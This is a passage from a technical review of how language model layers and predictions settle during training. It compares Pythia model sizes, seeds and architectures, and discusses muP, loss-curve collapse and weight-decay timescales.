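Wang and colleagues fitted a linear rule to recent weight updates and used it to predict the next movement. The predicted movement fell below half the length of the actual one earlier in each larger model, at step 58,000 in the 14M model, 31,000 in the 31M, 21,000 in the 70M, 15,000 in the 160M, 14,000 in the 410M and 11,000 in the 1.4B. By the end of the period studied, the fitted rule at most sizes implied that movement would shrink by at least about a third from one checkpoint to the next, but the actual weights moved much further than predicted. The earlier drop is therefore not evidence that larger models stop moving sooner.

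The late pockets in larger models are compatible with early settling because FRR measures the direction of movement, not its size. A layer's weights could make small, organized movements without changing its activations much. The late alignment in the 2.8B model is harder to reconcile with early settling. For alignment to rise, at least one of the two matrices has to turn its strongest directions, which is the kind of change most likely to lower CKA. It might not lower CKA, though, because activations also depend on the matrix's inputs, which may vary little along those directions. Plotting alignment and CKA for the same MLP over the same checkpoints would show whether its output changed as the directions turned.

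## Agreement between models trained from different random seeds

Measuring a layer against its own final state forces every settling curve to end at 1. Comparing two separately trained models at the same step avoids this problem. Fehlauer and colleagues made this comparison for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The models' predictions diverged early in training, then converged again, faster in larger models. This supports an effect of size that does not depend on the choice of endpoint, but the result is about outputs rather than individual layers. Few studies have compared individual layers across runs.

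### What separate runs can show

Comparing two runs with each other at the same training step removes the dependence on the final checkpoint, as the rotating hidden unit from the earlier example shows. Suppose two runs of that unit start at different angles and turn in the same direction at the same speed. Each run's CKA with its own last checkpoint rises to 1, but the CKA between the two runs stays constant because the angle between them never changes.

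Two runs can agree while both are still changing quickly, for instance when both are learning the same word frequencies, so agreement between them does not show that their layers have converged.

The runs come from *PolyPythias*, for which van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new models at each of five sizes, making ten per size with the originals. The software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so changing the seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. A difference between runs could therefore come from the initial weights, the data or both.

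### Measuring divergence between predictions

Fehlauer and colleagues compare predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If two models give token s the probabilities p(s) and q(s) in the same context, the divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s) / q(s))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and has no upper limit.

Suppose there are only two tokens. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model B gives each 0.5. The divergence of A from B is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The divergence of B from A is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, so the order matters. Fehlauer and colleagues average the divergence over pairs of runs and over contexts, and define convergence as the negative of this average.

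Other studies correlate the two models' probabilities instead, which can be misleading. Two untrained models make almost identical predictions, since both give every token nearly the same probability, but these predictions barely correlate because the small differences between tokens are random. Two models that have learned only word frequencies can correlate almost perfectly even if one is much more confident than the other.

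Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set. They compared the runs at step 0 and at roughly doubling intervals up to step 128,000.

### Four phases of agreement

Agreement did not rise steadily. It went through four phases, at about the same steps in all five sizes:

| Steps | Agreement between runs | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
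| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Overall token frequencies, mostly regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Context begins to matter, in different ways in different runs |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Earlier text in the context becomes more useful |

The last phase begins at about the time the model forms induction heads, which are attention heads that help it continue repeated sequences. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may stabilize training, but the only evidence is this timing.

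In the final phase, agreement rose faster in larger models. In the smallest models it barely rose, and they ended training with about as much agreement as they had at the start.

The two-token example shows how runs can grow apart while each one's loss falls. Suppose the first token is correct 90% of the time in each of two contexts. Both models start by giving it a probability of 0.5 in each context, so their divergence is 0 and their expected loss is 0.69. Then model A learns the right probability in the first context only, and model B in the second only. Each model's average loss falls to 0.51, but the divergence between them rises to 0.44. Once both models have learned both contexts, the loss is 0.33 and the divergence is 0 again.

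Real models may not complete this last step for every word. After step 256, runs still agreed fairly well on frequent tokens, but they diverged sharply on rare ones and ended up agreeing on them less than before training. Untrained models agree only in giving every token about the same probability, so this drop makes training look worse than it was. The loss fell almost steadily for rare tokens too.

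Runs also agreed more on function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. Function words are usually frequent, but frequency and word class were each associated with agreement in a regression that included both. Agreement was strongest on tokens that the final models found very easy to predict. Among harder tokens, agreement varied little with difficulty.

The pattern seems to extend beyond next-token prediction on the Pile. Pythia models went through broadly the same phases on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. Fehlauer and colleagues also examined the MultiBERTs, copies of BERT trained with different seeds to fill in missing words. Those models have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so the first two phases could not be observed, but agreement fell and then slowly recovered.

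### Learning rate and model size

Agreement changes fastest while the learning rate is still warming up, and Fehlauer and colleagues caution that the warm-up may distort the pattern. The third phase ends soon after the warm-up does, so the boundary at step 2,000 could partly reflect the learning rate schedule. Training the same models with a longer warm-up would show whether the boundary moves.

The learning rate cannot explain every difference between sizes, however, because the 14M, 31M and 70M models used the same learning rate but reached different levels of agreement. The 160M and 410M models had lower peak rates, so the cause of their faster recovery is less certain.

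A measure of attention gives similar results. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) estimated how much attention each token in a document receives from the whole model. They weighted each head's attention by the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream, then summed across heads. After removing the effect of position, they correlated the ranking of tokens in each finished Pythia run with the average of the other nine runs of the same size.

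| Model | Learning rate | Correlation with the other nine runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.001 | 0.78 |
| 31M | 0.001 | 0.87 |
| 70M | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 160M | 0.0006 | 0.95 |
| 410M | 0.0003 | 0.94 |

Most of the increase occurs among the three smallest models, where the learning rate is constant. These figures describe fully trained models, so they show that larger models agree more but don't show whether they agree sooner. Summing over heads also hides any difference between layers.

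### Stable runs and outliers

Most *PolyPythias* runs of the same size developed in similar ways, but two of the ten 410M runs, with seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes and unusually low final accuracy. To look for early signs of these problems, Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights, such as their norms. The model assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers entered one state too early and later returned to a previous one. The outliers departed from the usual order long before their accuracy dropped, but predicting final accuracy reliably still required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

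Seed 3 is one of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used, so it affects four of their ten pairs of 410M runs. It probably lowered the measured agreement at that size. If so, the advantage of larger models is greater than the reported curves show. The outliers may also explain why the 410M models score slightly below the 160M models in the attention comparison.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict linguistic labels, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. At every size, scores began to improve around step 1,000 and had mostly leveled off by step 10,000. The scores at different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99, but this exaggerates the similarity in timing. Each series being compared joined the results for seven tasks, so lasting differences in difficulty between tasks would raise the correlation even if the models learned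 at different times. Each probe also used a weighted mix of all the layers, so its scores can't show when any one layer converged.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between Pythia models on 10,000 texts. After leaving out the two outliers, they found that the other finished 410M runs differed from one another by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, while models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte.

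They also compared each checkpoint with the next one in the same run. After step 10,000, the predictions changed by similar amounts per 1,000 steps in models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. By this measure, changes in predictions do not slow down sooner in larger models.

Late in training, the larger models' predictions moved away from their earlier state more persistently. Kishino and colleagues measured how far predictions diverged from those at step 120,000 over the next 10,000 steps and found that the divergence grew as a power of the elapsed time. The exponent was 0.15 for the 410M model and 0.33 for the 6.9B model, so doubling the time increased the divergence by about 11% and 26%, respectively. The squared distance between weights had an exponent close to 1 at every size, so it roughly doubled when the time doubled. Weights can evidently keep drifting while predictions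 change much less.

### Agreement between architectures

Models of different designs can also come to resemble each other early in training. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B, which replaces attention with a running summary of the preceding text. Mamba has no public checkpoints, so they compared Pythia's checkpoints with the finished Mamba model, using the residual stream at each layer rather than the output of single sublayers.

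One measure was the overlap between nearest neighbors. For each of 10,000 tokens, it counted how many of the ten tokens with the most similar vectors were the same in both models. Unrelated models would share about 0.1% of these neighbors. The other measure was CKA after whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. This keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating the score.

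By both measures, Pythia resembled the finished Mamba model about as closely at step 5,000 (4% of training) as it did at the end. Whitened CKA makes the activations use all dimensions equally, so with 10,000 tokens and a width of 2,048, even unrelated activations would score about 0.17. But this bias is the same at every checkpoint, so it cannot explain why the similarity leveled off early.

The overall shape of Pythia's activations took longer to stabilize. The share of variance in the strongest direction and the evenness of variance across all directions leveled off only at about 25% of training, or step 36,000. The effective rank of the activations rose and then fell. These results are consistent with the early match, because whitening removes differences in variance, and nearest neighbors can stay the same while the activations as a whole stretch.

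A convergence date for a model or layer is therefore incomplete without the measure used to determine it. Pythia-1.4B converged at 4% of training when measured by which tokens lie close together, but at 25% when measured by how variance is spread. The choice of measure could also change how model sizes compare, if large models stabilize one property sooner and small models another.

Models do not always agree more on local structure than on global structure. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 finished models arrange sentences. The models' rankings of distances had an average correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only 0.10 within the smallest neighborhoods. Two models can share many nearest neighbors and still rank the distances among them differently, so the term "local agreement"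 needs a definition.

Predictions can appear to match across architectures even earlier. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared six seeds each of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV (a recurrent network), all trained on the same sequences in the same order. From step 80 onward, the log-probabilities the models assigned to words correlated at 0.93 or more, both between seeds and between architectures.

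The batches were a quarter the size of Pythia's, so in tokens, step 80 corresponds to about Pythia's step 20, and the last step, 4,000, to about step 1,000. That range includes the start of the phase in which Fehlauer and colleagues found predictions diverging sharply. The two results are compatible because a correlation can be high even when the probabilities themselves differ.

### Agreement inside the models

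Two training runs can produce models that give the same answers but compute them differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, varying only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another, but after further training on a new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities from separate regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

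Yang and Park then tried to transfer this ability from a good run to two poor ones. The poor runs' most likely token already matched the good run's 81% of the time. Training the poor runs to match the good run's predictions raised this to 83–84%, but their accuracy on the new task stayed at about 0.07. Training them to match the activations of the good run's fifth layer raised accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Even high agreement between outputs is therefore weak evidence of agreement between layers.

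Comparing the same layer in different runs is also harder than comparing outputs, because a function can appear in different layers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token in nine seeds each of four Pythia sizes. These heads consistently appeared around step 1,000, slightly earlier in larger models, but their layer varied. In the 14M models, they usually formed in either layer 3 or layer 4. A low similarity score between two runs at layer 3 could simply mean that the same function is one layer higher in one of them.

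Individual neurons rarely match between runs. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 Small runs and counted a neuron as universal if it correlated with one in another run far more strongly than chance would predict. By this measure, 4.7% of neurons were universal at step 100,000 and 5.7% at step 300,000. Universal neurons in the last layers were the most likely to remain universal, and those in the lower middle layers were the least likely. This differs from the bottom-up order in which layers settle, but it concerns a small minority of neurons in models of one size.

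In Pythia too, the differences between runs that affect performance seem to be in the later layers. Yang and Park repeated their transfer experiment with 160M and 410M models from *PolyPythias*, using questions that require combining two facts. At 160M, copying activations from a strong run to a weak one raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations from 0.26 to 0.40. At both sizes, this worked only with activations from deep layers. The early layers of different runs may already be similar enough for this task, or their differences may not affect it.

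## Model size compared under matched training settings

The Pythia models differ in learning rate and training tokens per parameter as well as in size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. Using identical settings would not fix this, because a learning rate that suits a narrow network can be too high for a wide one. Maximal update parameterization (muP) provides rules for adjusting the settings as networks get wider. Wide networks trained with these rules learn nearly the same things at the same steps early in training. If a few more settings match, small and large language models also have loss curves of the same shape.

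Nobody appears to have measured when layers settle in models of different sizes trained with matched settings. But the work on such models suggests a competing explanation for the Pythia result. The layers of small models may settle late because higher learning rates replace their old weights faster.

### Lazy learning

Most networks use standard parameterization, in which each layer's weights start as random numbers with variance inversely proportional to the layer's number of inputs, and one learning rate usually applies to the whole network. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) explains that as its width approaches infinity, such a network becomes a kernel method, which learns only how to combine a fixed set of features. In this regime, called lazy learning, the network's weights still move, but each layer represents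 its inputs the same way throughout training.

A small example shows how width makes a network lazy. Suppose the output is

f = (v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_N h_N) / √N

where N is the width, the h's are hidden units, and each v is either +1 or −1. Training needs to raise the output by 1. It can do this by moving every hidden unit by an amount δ in the direction of its v, which raises the output by N × δ / √N, or √N × δ. The units therefore have to move by only 1/√N. That is 0.1 at a width of 100 and 0.01 at a width of 10,000, so the wide network can fit the data while its features hardly change. Dividing by N instead of √N removes the effect, because every unit then has to move by 1 at any width.

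Laziness could make layers seem to settle early. At step 0, every layer of a completely lazy network would already have a CKA of 1 with its final state, and the layers of a partly lazy network would have high scores. Pythia's width grows fivefold from the 70M model to the 2.8B model, so some of the larger model's early resemblance to its final state could come from features that never moved far. Atanasov and colleagues note that networks of practical width behave differently from the infinite-width limit, so the 2.8B model is not completely lazy, but it could still be lazier than the 70M model.

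Diehl Martinez and colleagues computed the scores at step 0. If those scores were much higher in the 2.8B model than in the small ones, laziness would be a likely cause.

### Maximal update parameterization

muP scales the initial weights, the output and the learning rates so that features change at a comparable rate at every width. How it scales the learning rate depends on the optimizer. Adam, the basis of AdamW, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. If a unit has N inputs of size 1 and all its weights move in the direction that raises its output, the output changes by N × η. Doubling the width would double the change.

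muP lowers the learning rate of the hidden matrices in inverse proportion to the model's width, so researchers can tune the settings on a narrow model and transfer them to a wide one. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 350 random configurations on a 39-million-parameter model with a width of 256. They used the best one for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, multiplying the learning rate by 256 divided by the larger model's width.

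Pythia uses a single learning rate for each model and does not use muP, but its peak rates fall with width nearly as muP would require. The table shows each peak rate multiplied by the width and, separately, by the square root of the width.

| Model | Width | Peak learning rate | Rate × width | Rate × √width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.023 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.0006 | 0.46 | 0.017 |
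| 410M | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 0.31 | 0.010 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.0002 | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 0.41 | 0.008 |

The fourth column estimates how much a unit's output can change in one step if all its weights move together. This estimate is similar for the 70M and 2.8B models, even though their learning rates differ by a factor of 6.25. A lower learning rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the larger model learns features more slowly.

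The last column applies to random movement, such as the noise from small batches of text. Random changes partly cancel, so their sum grows with √N instead of N. By this estimate, noise moves a unit in the 70M model almost three times as far per step as one in the 2.8B model. The layers of small models could therefore keep drifting after they have learned what they can, while those of large models stay closer to their final state. Both estimates are rough because real inputs vary in size and real gradients are neither perfectly aligned nor completely random.

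### Networks of different widths under muP

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image classifiers and transformers at a range of widths under muP. The main experiments used new data or new random variations of the same images at every step, so that memorizing repeated examples would not affect the comparison.

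Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical loss curves. Vyas and colleagues also tracked the score each network gave to the correct answer for a particular image or missing word, and these scores followed almost the same path in wide networks. Differences between successive widths shrank as the networks got wider.

The networks were also similar internally. Vyas and colleagues compared feature kernels, the tables of similarities between inputs that CKA uses. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of about 5 million generated images, the CKA between a network's kernel and that of a wider one rose towards 1 as width increased. In transformers trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the MLP kernels and the attention matrices, which contain the weights that each head gives to earlier tokens, also converged as width increased.

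The width at which networks began to behave alike depended on the task. A width of 128 was nearly enough for a full pass through CIFAR-5m, about 512 was enough for four passes through ImageNet, and about 4,000 was needed for one pass through Wikitext-103. On ImageNet and in language modeling, narrower networks kept up at first and then fell behind, while wider ones kept up for longer.

These results imply that width would have little effect on settling among networks that are wide enough, because two networks with the same kernels at every step and the same stopping step must have the same CKA curves. However, all five Pythia models are narrower than 4,000 and trained on far more text than Wikitext-103 contains, so width would probably have some effect on them even under muP. The experiments do not show whether that effect would make narrow networks settle earlier or later, because Vyas and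 colleagues compared narrow networks with wide ones, whereas a settling curve compares each network with its own final state.

In small networks learning a simple task, loss curves matched closely across widths under muP but not under standard parameterization. Differences between networks of different widths trained without muP can therefore come from the parameterization rather than from size.

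### Why narrow networks fall behind

A narrow network might do worse than a wide one just because its result depends more on its random initial weights. Averaging the outputs of many networks with different initial weights removes this kind of variation. Vyas and colleagues built such ensembles and found that they did better than single narrow networks but still worse than a single wide one. They call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width, and found that it was larger on harder tasks.

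They explain the bias by splitting the task into patterns that a network learns at different speeds. In a lazy network the loss is

L(t) = y₁² e^(−2λ₁t) + y₂² e^(−2λ₂t) + …

where each λ is the speed at which the network learns one pattern and each y² is the share of the task that the pattern makes up. The speeds were almost the same at every width, but narrow networks had more of the task in the slow patterns.

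For example, suppose there are only two patterns, with speeds of 1 and 0.1. A wide network has 90% of the task in the fast pattern and a narrow one has 70%. By time 2, the loss has fallen from 1 to 0.08 for the wide network and to 0.21 for the narrow one. Averaging many narrow networks would not help, because they all have the same disadvantage.

Vyas and colleagues found a similar but slight difference when they applied the same calculation to features from trained image classifiers. This is evidence that width can affect the pace of learning even under matched training settings. It is less informative about how layers settle, because the formula assumes that features stay fixed.

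Repeated data widened the gaps. With several passes over 200,000 images, even the widest networks did not reach the same training loss, though their loss on new images did converge. The Pythia copy in the settling study repeated its data much less, making about one and a half passes. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass harmed benchmark scores.

### Loss curves of the same shape

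Vyas and colleagues compared networks after the same number of steps, but developers usually train larger models on more data. A fairer comparison may be between models that have completed the same fraction of a run suited to their size. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, made this comparison. They estimated the compute-optimal number of training tokens for each model, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, and then normalized the loss:

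ℓ(x, p) = (L(x × t\*, p) − L₀) / (L(t\*, p) − L₀)

Here p is the number of parameters, t\* is the compute-optimal number of tokens for that size, and x is the fraction of training completed. L₀ is the irreducible loss, the estimated loss that would remain however large the model and dataset were. A normalized loss of 1.5 means the reducible part of the loss is 50% higher than it will be at the end of training.

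Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on two tasks, predicting tokens from generated images and predicting chess moves. The transformers followed muP and had three layers, with widths from 768 to 2,048. After normalization, the loss curves for all sizes overlapped, which researchers call collapse. Varying depth instead of width gave similar results.

Every normalized curve, like every settling curve, ends at 1, so the curves have to agree at the last step. To check that the collapse wasn't only a result of this shared endpoint, Qiu and colleagues trained each model with five seeds and compared the differences between sizes with those between seeds. At a constant learning rate, the two were about equal for most of training. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the differences between the normalized curves became smaller than the variation between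 seeds, in some cases for the whole second half of training. This effect, which Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse, occurs because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels much of the random variation that persists through a run.

### Why power laws collapse

The collapse follows from two regularities that researchers often see in training. The reducible loss tends to fall as a power of the number of tokens t and as a power of the number of parameters p. With suitable units, this gives

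L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where μ and ν are positive constants. Training takes about 6tp arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when

μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν)

Writing r for ν/μ, the first power at the end of a compute-optimal run is t\*^(−μ) = r p^(−ν). At a fraction x of the run, it is x^(−μ) times as large. The normalized loss is therefore

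ℓ = (r x^(−μ) p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) / (r p^(−ν) + p^(−ν)) = (r x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

Every term contains p^(−ν), which cancels, so the curve no longer depends on the size of the model.

The table gives a numerical example in arbitrary units, with both exponents equal to 0.5. The larger model trains on proportionally more tokens in the first two rows and on the same number as the smaller model in the last two.

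| Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss after a quarter of training | Reducible loss at the end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 |

Loss curves have the same shape across model sizes when the amount of training data is proportional to model size. If all models get the same amount of data, the small model has almost finished improving after a quarter of the run, because its size limits the loss more than the amount of data does. Pythia trained all its models on the same number of tokens, so its loss curves should not collapse onto a single curve.

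The power laws describe training at a constant learning rate, and a schedule that lowers the rate changes the loss curves. Qiu and colleagues explain why the curves for different model sizes still collapse onto one another. Gradient noise raises the loss by an amount that depends on the learning rate, so lowering the rate lowers the loss. At any given fraction of training, the noise was in nearly the same proportion to the reducible loss at every size. A schedule therefore multiplies the loss by about the same factor in small and large models, which keeps the curves aligned.

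### What breaks the collapse

Qiu and colleagues also changed the settings to see when the collapse would fail. In one test, they trained seven-layer networks of different widths with the same learning rate instead of following muP. The normalized curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. Training dynamics can evidently differ between sizes without visibly affecting the final loss.

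Qiu and colleagues also tested changing how the amount of data grew with model size. For the chess models, the compute-optimal number of tokens grew as the number of parameters to the power of 1.02. When they raised this exponent to 1.2, the larger models made more of their progress early and slowed down later. The final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves no longer collapsed. In Pythia the exponent is effectively 0, a much larger departure in the opposite direction, so its small models, rather than its large ones, should make most of their progress early.

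### Collapse in larger language models

Bergsma and colleagues at Cerebras tested whether the collapse holds in language models of more practical sizes, where depth, batch size and weight decay vary as well as width. They analyzed about 600 loss curves from models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, dividing each curve by its final training loss. The curves collapsed when the learning rate schedule, tokens per parameter (TPP) and AdamW timescale matched across sizes.

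The timescale comes from the way AdamW updates the weights. If θ stands for the weights and u for the update that Adam computes from the gradients, one step is

θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η uₜ

where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Each step shrinks the existing weights by a fraction ηλ and adds something new, so the weights are a moving average of past updates. The average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps. Bergsma and colleagues divide this number by the total number of steps to get a normalized timescale, τ. In models with 610 million parameters, they varied the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size, and runs with the same τ had very similar loss curves whichever setting had changed.

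In a simple model of noisy training, a short timescale τ makes the loss fall quickly at first, then level off at a higher floor set by noise. At a constant learning rate, the share of the initial error remaining in the loss after a fraction x of training is e^(−2x/τ), and the noise floor is proportional to 1/τ. A run with τ = 0.1 has 2% of its initial error left after 20% of training, compared with 37% for a run with τ = 0.4, but its noise floor is four times as high.

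Decaying the learning rate lengthens the timescale and reduces the noise. Runs that began with a short timescale have more noise to remove, so their loss drops more towards the end. Runs with a longer timescale therefore make a larger share of their total improvement early.

Increasing TPP makes the loss fall sooner and then stay flat for longer. If v is a model's TPP divided by the compute-optimal value, which is about 20, the power laws give

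ℓ = (1 + (vx)^(−a)) / (1 + v^(−a))

for a constant learning rate, where a is the shared exponent for size and data. When v is large, the terms containing it are small for most of training, so ℓ is already close to 1.

Bergsma and colleagues used these findings to train Celerity, a family of models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, in groups at 20, 80 and 234 TPP. The loss curves collapsed tightly at 80 TPP. At 20 TPP they differed slightly early in training, which the team attributes to the length of the warm-up. At 234 TPP the larger models departed from the common curve late in training, when their loss fell further on the training data than on held-out text. The loss curves of Llama-2, an earlier model family in which TPP and timescale vary with size, did not collapse.

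A departure from the common curve can also reveal a fault in training. The first 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity run had a numerical error that became visible in the ordinary loss curve only after 90% of training. Comparing the run's normalized curve with a smaller model's showed that the problem had begun at about 60%.

The collapse of loss curves shows that models of different sizes can improve at the same relative pace, but their layers may not settle at the same pace, since layers can change while the loss stays flat. Comparing settling curves within one Celerity group would test directly whether they do, because the models have the same number of tokens per parameter (TPP) and the same timescale but differ thirteenfold in number of parameters.

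### Tokens per parameter in Pythia

Pythia's TPP falls from about 4,300 in the 70M model to 107 in the 2.8B model, so v falls from 215 to 5.35. With an illustrative exponent of 0.3, the formula above gives a reducible loss after a fifth of training that is 10% above its final value in the 70M model and 23% above it in the 2.8B model. On this basis, the smallest model's loss should flatten earliest, whereas CKA shows layers settling earlier in larger models.

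The formula is only a rough guide to Pythia. It assumes a constant learning rate and cannot represent the late rise in loss that Godey and colleagues found in the smaller models. Bergsma and colleagues did not test above 1,280 TPP and warn that the patterns may change at extreme values. Pythia's timescale also lengthens with model size, which should shift more of the larger models' improvement to early in training and partly offset the effect of TPP.

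The CKA result is harder to explain by the amount of training when training is measured in tokens per parameter (TPP). After a fifth of the run, the 2.8B model had seen about 21 tokens per parameter, while the 70M model had seen more than 850. If layers settled after a certain number of tokens per parameter, the 70M model's layers would have settled long before the 2.8B model's. The smaller model's layers may have learned most of what they could and then kept changing with little benefit to the loss. A high learning rate would encourage such changes.

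### How much of the early weights remains

Weight decay provides a way to estimate how quickly training replaces old weights. Each AdamW step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ. Over many steps, the share of an early checkpoint's weights that remains is approximately

exp(−S × peak learning rate × weight decay)

where S is the sum, over the remaining steps, of the learning rate divided by its peak. For Pythia's cosine schedule, which ends at a tenth of the peak, S is about 50,900 from 20% of training to the end.

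Pythia's weight decay is 0.01 in the full list of settings published by Biderman and colleagues, but 0.1 in the configuration file that EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, released for the deduplicated 70M model. The file is probably the better guide to that run, since it contains the settings for the training software. The published list does not mark weight decay as one of the settings that vary with model size, so the table applies each value to all five models.

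| Model | AdamW timescale at peak rate, weight decay 0.1 | Share of weights left, weight decay 0.1 | Share of weights left, weight decay 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 10,000 steps | 0.6% | 60% |
| 160M | 16,700 steps | 4.7% | 74% |
| 410M | 33,300 steps | 22% | 86% |
| 1.4B | 50,000 steps | 36% | 90% |
| 2.8B | 62,500 steps | 44% | 92% |

With either value, the 2.8B model keeps more of its early weights than the 70M model, which matches the order of the CKA scores. Small models' layers might therefore settle late because of their learning rates rather than their size. This is an inference from the training settings that nobody appears to have tested. It also assumes that weight decay acts directly on the weights, as in AdamW, but the Pythia settings list the optimizer only as Adam.

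New updates can rebuild what weight decay removes, so the share of the old weights that remains does not measure how similar the old and new weights are. If the updates were orthogonal to the old weights and the norm of the weights stayed the same, the cosine similarity between old and new weights would equal that share. For the 70M model with a weight decay of 0.1, it would be 0.006. But the model's MLP activations had an average CKA of about 0.5 with their final state, so training must have rebuilt much of the earlier arrangement.

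The explanation also doesn't account for differences between layers. Weight decay shrinks the matrices in every layer of a model by the same proportion, but early layers settle first, and the gap between small and large models comes mainly from later layers. Faster replacement could still contribute to the gap if small changes in the weights accumulate from layer to layer. But the 2.8B model has more layers over which changes could accumulate, so the changes in each layer would have to be much smaller.

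*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models pretrained with stronger weight decay adapted better to new tasks in fine-tuning, and that the best weight decay values were above the usual 0.1. This suggests that weight decay affects how easily a model changes, but it is only indirect evidence about drift during pretraining, which is different from adapting to a new task.

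### Separating size from the training recipe

Some Pythia models of different sizes share a peak learning rate, so their existing checkpoints could test whether the replacement of old weights explains when layers settle. The 6.9B and 12B models both peak at 0.00012. With a weight decay of 0.1, each would end training with about 54% of its weights from the 20% point remaining. If the 12B model's layers settled clearly earlier than the 6.9B model's, the replacement of old weights could not be the reason. The 14M, 31M and 70M models also share a peak learning rate, so they could extend the test to small sizes. TPP still differs within each group.

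Earlier versions of some models allow the opposite comparison, with size fixed and the recipe changed. Biderman and colleagues first trained the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models with batches of 4 million tokens and later retrained them with 2 million. If the number of tokens stayed the same, the earlier runs took half as many steps. With the same learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1, weight decay alone would have shrunk the earlier 160M model's weights at 20% of training to 22% of their size by the end, instead of 4.7%. If its layers settled earlier, the recipe would have to be the cause. The larger batches also reduce gradient noise, so this comparison could not isolate weight decay.

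The two versions seem to differ in performance. In *Pythia-160m vs Pythia-160m-v0*, the Hugging Face user prshnthrv measured a perplexity of 11.80 for the earlier 160M model and 12.92 for the retrained one on part of the Pile's test set, a difference of about 0.09 in the loss. EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-70M* reports no difference in benchmark performance between the two versions of the suite, but benchmarks can miss a difference of this kind.

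Training one model size several times with different weight decays but the same learning rate, batch size and data could separate the causes more cleanly. If stronger weight decay delayed settling, the next step would be to train different model sizes with the same timescale for weight decay to replace old weights. If the 70M model used a weight decay of 0.1, the 2.8B model would need 0.625 at its own learning rate to match that timescale. Any remaining difference in settling could not come from the timescale.

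## When circuits and output predictions form at different sizes

The layers of larger Pythia models settle earlier, but the functions whose formation researchers have timed appear at about the same step at every size. These functions, which include attention heads that continue repeated text and the circuits that use them, all appear in the first 3% of training. The readout also reorganizes in this early window at three sizes. Later in training, models of different sizes differ in which data move their weights towards their final values, and perhaps in how well learned features carry over to later checkpoints. A small model can therefore be a fair stand-in for a large one on only some questions.

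### Induction heads

An induction head helps a model continue repeated text. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. Usually, a head in an earlier layer first adds information about the previous token to each token's residual stream, and the induction head then attends to positions whose previous token matches the current one.

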